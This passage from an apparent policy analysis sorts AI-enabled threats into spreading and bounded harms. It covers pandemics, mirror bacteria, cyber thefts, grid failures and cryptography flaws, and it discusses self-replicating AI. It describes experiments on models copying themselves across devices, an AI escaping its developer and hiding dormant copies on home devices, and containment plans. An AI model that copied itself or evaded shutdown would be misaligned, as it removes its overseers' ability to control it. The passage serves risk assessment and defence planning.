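A small improvement could still matter if many people try. In the earlier example, 100 groups each had a 1% chance of success, which gave a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. Multiplying each group's chance by 1.4 would raise the 63% to 76%, and multiplying it by 2.6 would raise it to 93%. However, an exercise in a well-equipped laboratory isn't an attack, and the 1% was invented.

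The trial's main weakness is its age. Participants used models from mid-2025, and those available in December 2026 are much more capable. The trial also tested only novices, but people who already have some training are the closest to being able to carry out an attack. It therefore doesn't show that today's models are safe when trained biologists use them.

### Which threats to test for first

AI companies can't test their models for every possible misuse, so they have to choose which to test for. Jaspreet Pannu, Thomas Inglesby and colleagues, most of them biosecurity researchers, argued in 2024 that evaluations of AI models should start with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic or a harm of similar scale, and that developers should run these tests before release. Biologists have spent decades deciding which experiments need special precautions, and Pannu and colleagues wanted AI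 companies to use that experience.

Their proposal is a sensible version of the distinction between spreading and bounded harms. They focus on germs that could cause a pandemic, a much smaller group than germs that can pass from one person to another. Being wrong about where to look first also does less harm than being wrong about what to ban, since a company that tests for pandemic threats can test for toxins a month later.

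Severance and colleagues came to a similar view after the Munich exercise, in which fictional extremists used AI design tools to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. The 14 senior participants discussed how to respond, and the report concluded that the scenario was plausible and that AI tools for biology needed safeguards. The organisers wrote the plot and chose the death toll, so the exercise is not evidence of how likely such an attack is, though it may have helped officials think through a crisis.

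### When prevention isn't enough

In *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat*, a Lawfare article, Feldman and Feldman (2025) share the same fear but reach a different conclusion. They write about protein language models, which are trained on biological sequences and can propose new proteins. Filters on the models' output don't work well because nobody can yet tell reliably from a sequence alone whether a new protein is harmful. Many of the models are also open source, and people can run them in private. Feldman and Feldman conclude that prevention can't be the only strategy, and want the government to be able to design a treatment within days and manufacture it within weeks.

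They also say, "Offense needs to succeed only once", which is usually an argument for prevention. They explain that attackers have the easier job because a treatment has to work, be safe for patients and be possible to make in bulk, and most designs fail at least one of these tests. By their own account, then, the United States would start behind the attackers. They admit that it has no standing capacity to produce such treatments in large amounts. This is a good reason to build that capacity, but it also makes delaying the attackers more valuable.

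Sherwood-Randall and colleagues deal with this better, because they want both to prevent attacks and to limit their damage. They agree that biology favours attackers, partly because germs copy themselves, and they would require safety tests for advanced AI models and screening of DNA orders. But they doubt that these measures will always work. Their main idea is that good defences can deter an attack. A government that expects its enemy to detect an outbreak early, contain it and recover has less reason to start one, even if it thinks nobody could prove who was responsible.

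Better defences probably deter governments more than they deter people who want to kill as many others as possible. A terrorist who would be satisfied with a hundred deaths may not care that the health service can prevent a million. Better defences would still prevent those million deaths, so the case for them doesn't depend on whether they deter attackers.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the scientists who know most about mirror bacteria doubt that any defence against them would be good enough. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and all known life builds its proteins from left-handed components. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite form of every such molecule.

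In *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists called on their colleagues not to create mirror cells, which some of the 38 had themselves hoped to make. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to detect bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. The scientists couldn't rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through soil and water and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought antibiotics might save some patients and people might protect some crops, but they doubted that anyone could reverse the spread in the wild.

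If the scientists are right, mirror bacteria fit the third premise of the case for denying access, that later effort can't limit the loss, far better than SARS or even COVID-19 does. Their harm would also spread and be permanent, as Taleb's ruin argument requires. The scientists want nobody to make these organisms, even with built-in safety features, unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe. This is closer to Joy's relinquishment than to restrictions on who may use a technology.

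In 2024 they thought that making a mirror cell would take at least a decade and a large investment. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that in July 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota announced a synthetic cell that can copy its genome, grow and divide. This progress is a reason not to rely on the 2024 estimate, even though the new cell is an ordinary one and not a mirror cell.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie is more hopeful about surviving such a disaster. In his 2025 interview, he included mirror bacteria among the threats that his plan of masks, clean air and early detection is meant to address. Filters stop particles whether or not their molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. He therefore disagrees that people would be defenceless, but he gives no reason to make the bacteria.

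Masks and filters would not protect forests, wild animals or most farmland. Even if Snyder-Beattie's plan kept nearly everyone alive for the first year, they would still need food the next year. Giving up mirror bacteria now would sacrifice very little, because no patient, farmer or company depends on them yet.

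## Which AI-enabled threats spread and which stay bounded

Anthrax, SARS and mirror bacteria are all biological threats, but they need different policies. Anthrax doesn't pass between people, health services stopped SARS, and nobody may be able to stop mirror bacteria. So knowing that a threat is biological, or even that it is contagious, doesn't settle whether to deny access or rely on mitigation. Four questions get closer:

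1. Does each victim create new victims without more work by the attacker?
2. If so, can defenders push R below 1 in time to prevent most of the damage?
3. Do many places share one weakness?
4. Can the victims recover what they lose?

The case for denying access is strongest when a harm spreads, defenders can't stop it in time and the victims can't recover. A shared weakness matters most for harms that don't spread, because it lets one attack hit thousands of places at once. The table applies the questions to ten threats that AI models could make easier or more common. Some answers are judgements that people could reasonably dispute, and better attacks or defences could change them.

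| Threat | New victims without the attacker? | R below 1 in time? | Shared weakness? | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or toxin attack | No | Already below 1 | No | Not deaths |
| Fraud | Rarely | Usually already below 1 | Sometimes | Some of the money |
| Break-in or theft at one company | No | Already below 1 | Sometimes | Partly |
| Attack on a power grid | Only within the grid | Rarely, because a collapse is so fast | Yes | Usually within days |
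| Broken encryption | No | Already below 1 | Yes | Systems yes, exposed secrets no |
| Computer worm | Yes | Not for the fastest | Yes | Usually, with backups |
| Pandemic disease | Yes | Depends on the disease | Yes, if few people are immune | Not deaths |
| Self-copying AI | Only in tests so far | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |
| Persuasive content | Sometimes | Usually already below 1 | Yes, the large platforms | Partly |
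| Leaked model weights | Copies spread, but harm doesn't | No | No | No |

### Bounded harms can be very large

In 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 14 people and injuring thousands. Some hospital staff fell ill from vapour on patients' clothes. But sarin can't multiply, so the harm was limited by the amount the attackers had brought and soon stopped spreading. Toxins such as ricin are limited in the same way because, although they come from living things, they don't multiply inside a victim.

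Fraud is usually bounded too, because the criminal has to deceive each victim. Pyramid schemes are an exception, because the organisers use newcomers' money to pay early investors, who then tell their friends how well they have done. In Albania, companies running such schemes came to owe investors almost half of the country's annual output before collapsing in 1997. About 2,000 people died in the unrest that followed. An AI model that writes persuasive messages makes ordinary fraud cheaper, but it doesn't make the victims recruit one another.

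In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed a North Korean group. Binance shut down for several days and used its reserves to replace the stolen coins (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). By early November, investigators and companies had frozen about $3 billion. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI deputy director, thought the thieves had moved about half the money so many times that recovering more would be incredibly difficult.

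The Binance theft was bounded because the hackers would have to break into another exchange to steal from its customers. Yet they took more than the Code Red worm cost, even after adjusting for inflation. Code Red infected almost 360,000 machines and cost an estimated $2.6 billion.

Bounded harms can also have fat tails, because a thief who has to break into each target separately can still find one worth more than dozens of others. Greig cites the research firm Chainalysis, which attributes more than $13 billion in cryptocurrency losses since 2021 to suspected North Korean hackers. If that total includes the Binance theft, that theft alone accounts for nearly half of it. Taleb and colleagues, by contrast, put localized harm and thin tails in the same column of their table.

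It isn't clear how much AI contributed. Binance first traced the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop and later found other points of breach. The hackers destroyed their tools and traces, which made the theft harder to investigate. They later moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, but Tom Robinson of the research firm Elliptic thought they were probably using ordinary automation under human supervision.

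### A break-in for $168

A test published in December 2026 gives a better idea of what AI can do without help. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the quickest cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The previous version of the model needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

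This was a rapid advance. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier, much weaker test network. The AI Security Institute reported that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Attacking a real company would probably cost more than $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was watching the network for intruders, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. A security team has a fair chance of noticing an attack that takes 15 hours. The $168 also leaves out what a criminal would spend on choosing a victim and turning access into money.

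Even so, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts at that price, or about 60 if real companies were 100 times as expensive to break into. If the cost of running a model keeps falling 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, the original price per attempt would fall to $13 in a year.

The limit on a bounded harm is reassuring only if each attack takes the attacker real effort. A criminal with enough computing power could now run thousands of separate attacks without any of them spreading. Unlike a worm, which multiplies on its own, these attacks increase only with the criminal's budget. An AI company can also stop them all by closing the criminal's account, unless the criminal is running an open-weight model.

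### Easy nukes

Nick Bostrom considered an extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are very hard to make, but he asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion using ordinary household materials. He called this possibility "easy nukes".

An explosion in one city doesn't set off another elsewhere, so each attack would be bounded. But Bostrom thought that among billions of people there would always be some who wanted to destroy a city out of ideology, hatred or madness. He concluded that civilisation would almost certainly be devastated unless governments became far better at preventing such attacks. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a comparable economic collapse.

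If each explosion killed 100,000 people, killing 15% of the world's population would take about 12,000 explosions. With one attacker per explosion, that is one attacker for every 670,000 people, or about 13 in a city the size of London. Hospitals and emergency planning would save some of the wounded, but no response could make such a world safe.

Prevention can therefore be the better policy even for a harm that doesn't spread. The total damage depends on how many attackers there are, how many attacks each one carries out and how much damage each attack does. That total can become intolerable because the harm spreads or because many people can each destroy a city. The third premise in the argument for denying access, that later effort can't limit the loss, holds for easy nukes even though they don't copy themselves.

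If household materials were enough to make a bomb, governments would have to watch everyone to prevent attacks. As a remedy, Bostrom imagined a worldwide system in which each person wore a device with cameras and microphones, and he acknowledged that a government could use it to oppress people. Toner's example of uranium in ordinary soil raises the same problem. Denying access becomes more valuable as a weapon gets easier to use, but it also becomes harder and more intrusive.

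None of the bounded threats in the table is an easy nuke yet. Aum Shinrikyo had laboratories, trained chemists and ample money, and its subway attack killed 14 people. Computer break-ins are much cheaper, but most victims recover. A cheap break-in that could do lasting physical damage would be more worrying, which is one reason people are concerned about power grids.

### One weakness in many places

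On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. An attacker who took control of such an update could deliberately cause the same damage or worse.

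The computers did not pass the fault to one another, so isolating them would not have helped. Precautions would have worked better. CrowdStrike could have sent the update to a small group of customers first, and an airline that used several security products would have lost only some of its computers. Like Slammer, common-cause harm can reach all its victims before anyone responds, so hardening matters more than response.

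A blackout has features of both common-cause and spreading harm. When an overloaded power line shuts off, its current moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. Each failure can cause another without the attacker's help, but nothing copies itself, and the failures stop at the edge of the connected grid. Large blackouts have also happened without an attack. In August 2003, faults that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In April 2025, most of Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds, and most customers had it back by the next morning.

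Hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but workers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. Recovery would take much longer if an attack destroyed large transformers, since a replacement can take two years or more to arrive. So whether a grid can recover depends partly on how many spare transformers its owners keep. They can also install equipment that automatically splits a failing grid into separate parts, which limits the spread of the failure much as closing wards limits the spread of an epidemic.

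Hendrycks and colleagues would limit the spread of technology that helps people attack power grids, which seems right as a temporary measure. But a blackout usually ends in days, and engineers already know how to limit its size, so the case for a permanent restriction is weaker than it is for technology that helps people cause a pandemic.

### Withholding a discovery while people replace their systems

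On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that keeps online communication secure. The flaws are mathematical, so correcting a programming error would not remove them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the public was in no immediate danger and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

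Widely used cryptography is an example of a shared weakness. Banks, hospitals and governments use the same few methods because experts have tested them for decades. Someone who can break one of these methods can use the same attack wherever the method is used, without needing a worm to spread it.

The two companies are keeping the methods secret, which denies attackers access to a capability, and moving to the newer standards, which is hardening, a form of mitigation. Secrecy without replacement would only postpone the danger, and publishing the methods immediately would leave everyone exposed until they had replaced their systems. Combining secrecy with replacement creates an adaptation buffer like the one Project Glasswing gave software companies.

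Nobody knows how long this buffer will last. Two companies made such discoveries in the same few months, so a third could too, and Anthropic and OpenAI warn that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. They have moved their deadline for switching their cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they can't replace anyone else's systems. After Code Red, thousands of owners failed to install a simple patch within six weeks, and changing a hospital's cryptography is a much bigger job.

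Secrecy also makes things harder for defenders. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two notices that US agencies published on December 2. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, it and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, but a hospital manager can't tell from them how urgently to act or which systems to replace first. Attackers also learned from the announcement that there was something to find. The announcement was probably worth that risk, because few owners would hurry to replace their systems without being told why.

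Replacing the cryptography protects only messages sent after the change. Spies may already have recorded earlier encrypted messages, and can keep them until they find a way to read them.

### AI systems that copy themselves

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an AI agent as self-replicating only if it sets up a complete working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision. The copy must include the model's parameters, the program that runs the model and the software it depends on. A worm whose copies all query a model on one central computer doesn't meet this definition, and defenders can stop it by switching off that computer.

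In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself, including renting computers, obtaining money, copying a model's parameters and continuing to run once installed. The best models could do many of the simpler tasks, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

The October 2026 evidence review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It weighs two studies from 2025, one suggesting that models may be able to copy themselves and the other suggesting that they fall short. Neither shows an AI system replicating for long against realistic obstacles. This is a fair reading of the two studies, but the models in them are now far behind the best ones.

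The worm built by Guan and colleagues in Toronto, which ran its own model on machines it had taken over, is stronger evidence. They found that individual attacks often failed, but the worm kept going because it didn't depend on any one machine and other copies could try again.

That worm needed machines with powerful graphics chips. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, asked whether small models could replicate without them. They concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that such models might be only months away from copying themselves between devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They warned that a system with no central point would be hard to shut down.

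*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) summarises the experiments. In one, Zhou and Freeman divided a model among 15 television boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes. In another, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed the copying process on all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. But each machine had an open entry point that needed no password, and the model directing the process ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to run it.

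Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication or hacking, and that Zhou and Freeman had designed them to succeed. He has a good point about what they demonstrated, because a system that depends on a separate server has the central point that Zhou and Freeman warned would be missing. But they had described these limits themselves, and their warning was about what small models will soon be able to do. That warning assumes that small models will continue to improve at their past rate.

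Speed matters here as much as in other outbreaks. Zhou and Freeman expect copies to double over a period of days. If they double every five days when nobody interferes, then in the simplest growth model defenders can bring R below 1 by removing each copy within about a week of its arrival, on average. For Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, they would have had about 12 seconds. A week is long enough for people to act, but only if they can find the copies, and very few people check television boxes for intruders.

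A self-copying system may do little harm. It uses other people's electricity and internet connections, but anything worse depends on what the copies do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes worms that people release deliberately from AI systems that copy themselves on their own initiative. Keeping a capable model away from criminals helps prevent deliberate releases, but it doesn't stop a model from escaping from its own developer, who must have access to it.

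### Containing an AI that has escaped

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats these two cases separately and sets out what a response might involve. Governments need a plan for responding when regaining control would be extremely costly, but they can only act beforehand when it would be impossible.

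Gruetzemacher's plan begins with containment, cutting the AI off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories or power it needs. Governments would then have to remove the AI before lifting the restrictions. He warns that a capable system might hide dormant copies of itself on people's home devices and restart when the networks came back. Lifting containment too soon would then be like ending a lockdown while some people are still infectious.

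The best time to act is soon after an escape, when the system still depends on a few identifiable computers. A large population of copies would be much harder to remove, even if none of them was very capable. In the worst case, governments might have to shut down power supplies, which would disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would use a measure only when the damage it prevents is at least comparable to the damage it causes. He would also build up food and power reserves, so that leaders could act with less harm to the public.

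He also thinks that hardening can turn some impossible situations into extremely costly ones. For example, robots could need regular permission from a system that people control, and power stations could have manual switches that no hacker can override. Whether defenders can stop a spreading harm in time therefore depends partly on what they have already built.

Gruetzemacher calls these measures politically achievable, but they would need robot makers and power companies in many countries to cooperate, and he admits that some would have limited effect otherwise. He leaves detection to other researchers, which is a serious practical gap because a plan for the first few days only helps if someone knows the AI has escaped.

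### Messages and models that people pass on

A rumour spreads when people repeat it, so it can meet the definition of self-propagating harm. In 2012, Sharad Goel and colleagues studied seven kinds of online sharing and found that nearly all chains were short, with most ending within one step of the source. Even when something spread widely, it often did so through a few people with huge audiences, which is closer to a broadcast than to an epidemic.

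If R is below 1, an attacker who wants to reach more people has to post more messages. With an R of 0.5, for every 1,000 people who see a message directly from the attacker, about 1,000 more see it because someone shared it. An AI model that writes 100 times as many messages could reach up to 100 times as many people, but the harm would remain bounded. If AI also made the messages more tempting to share and raised R to 0.9, each message would reach five times as many people. If R rose above 1, a message could keep spreading without the attacker posting more.

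Platforms can reduce sharing without judging a message's content. In April 2020, WhatsApp began letting users forward the most widely forwarded messages to only one chat at a time. It later reported a 70% drop in such messages. But some rumours spread too fast for this kind of limit to work. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day as fears about the bank spread online, and regulators closed it the next day. The rumour was partly accurate, so a rule against false information wouldn't have stopped it.

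Leaked model weights also spread from person to person, because anyone who downloads them can share them again. Meta gave approved researchers access to its model LLaMA in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Each download can create a new attacker, but it doesn't hurt anyone unless someone uses the model to do harm.

The right policy for leaked weights depends on the worst thing the model can help someone do. Leaking a model that can at worst help with fraud means more fraud, but a single leak of one that can help a novice start a pandemic could lead to an uncontrolled outbreak. Theft can also remove the delay that Toner's approach relies on, because thieves would have the leading model itself rather than an open-weight model that lags behind it. The AI Security Institute cautions that its measurements of that lag don't predict whether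 open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in hacking ability.

### How laws and companies sort threats

Few rules for advanced AI distinguish harms that spread from harms that don't. The table compares two laws with the 2025 versions of two companies' safety policies.

| Rule | Main test | Does it consider spread or recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Significant effects on the EU market, health, safety, rights or society | Partly |
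| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | It considers recovery |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025) | How much a model helps people make weapons of mass destruction or speeds up AI research | No |

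Under the EU's definition of systemic risk, the effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which consists of the businesses that build products on an AI model. A flaw in the model could reach all those products at once, so the phrase describes common-cause harm better than self-propagating harm, even though it sounds like contagion. The law's introductory text does mention chain reactions and models that copy themselves. Of these rules, a code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 comes closest to the four questions. It calls for companies to consider how quickly a harm develops, whether it cascades and how hard it is to reverse.

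SB 53 sorts threats by size and covers certain kinds of incident, including help with making chemical or biological weapons, and cyberattacks or thefts that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The Binance theft was more than six times the law's financial threshold, but it wouldn't count unless a model had carried it out without such oversight. OpenAI's threshold is much higher. A theft would have to be at least 30 times the size of the Binance theft to reach $200 billion.

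OpenAI also asks whether a harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which is close to asking whether victims can recover. But it puts biological and chemical threats in one category, so a nerve agent is grouped with a contagious virus. Anthropic's policy groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but the company has treated them differently in practice. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had run no specific chemical tests of its own on Claude Opus 4 because it was prioritizing biological risks. Pannu and colleagues had recommended a similar order of priority.

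Self-copying AI has become less prominent in these policies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that past versions of both companies' policies listed autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI placed it among subjects that need more research. That decision made sense when models were failing many of the RepliBench tasks, but the 2026 results are a reason to reconsider it.

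Sorting threats by size covers easy nukes and broken cryptography, which a rule about contagion would miss. It also catches most spreading harms, since spread is one of the most common ways for a single incident to become enormous. But a threshold for single incidents can miss cheap attacks that someone repeats. If a criminal used AI to break into 6,000 companies and did $200,000 of damage to each, the total would be $1.2 billion. Whether that reached SB 53's threshold could depend on whether a court counted the break-ins as one incident or 6,000.
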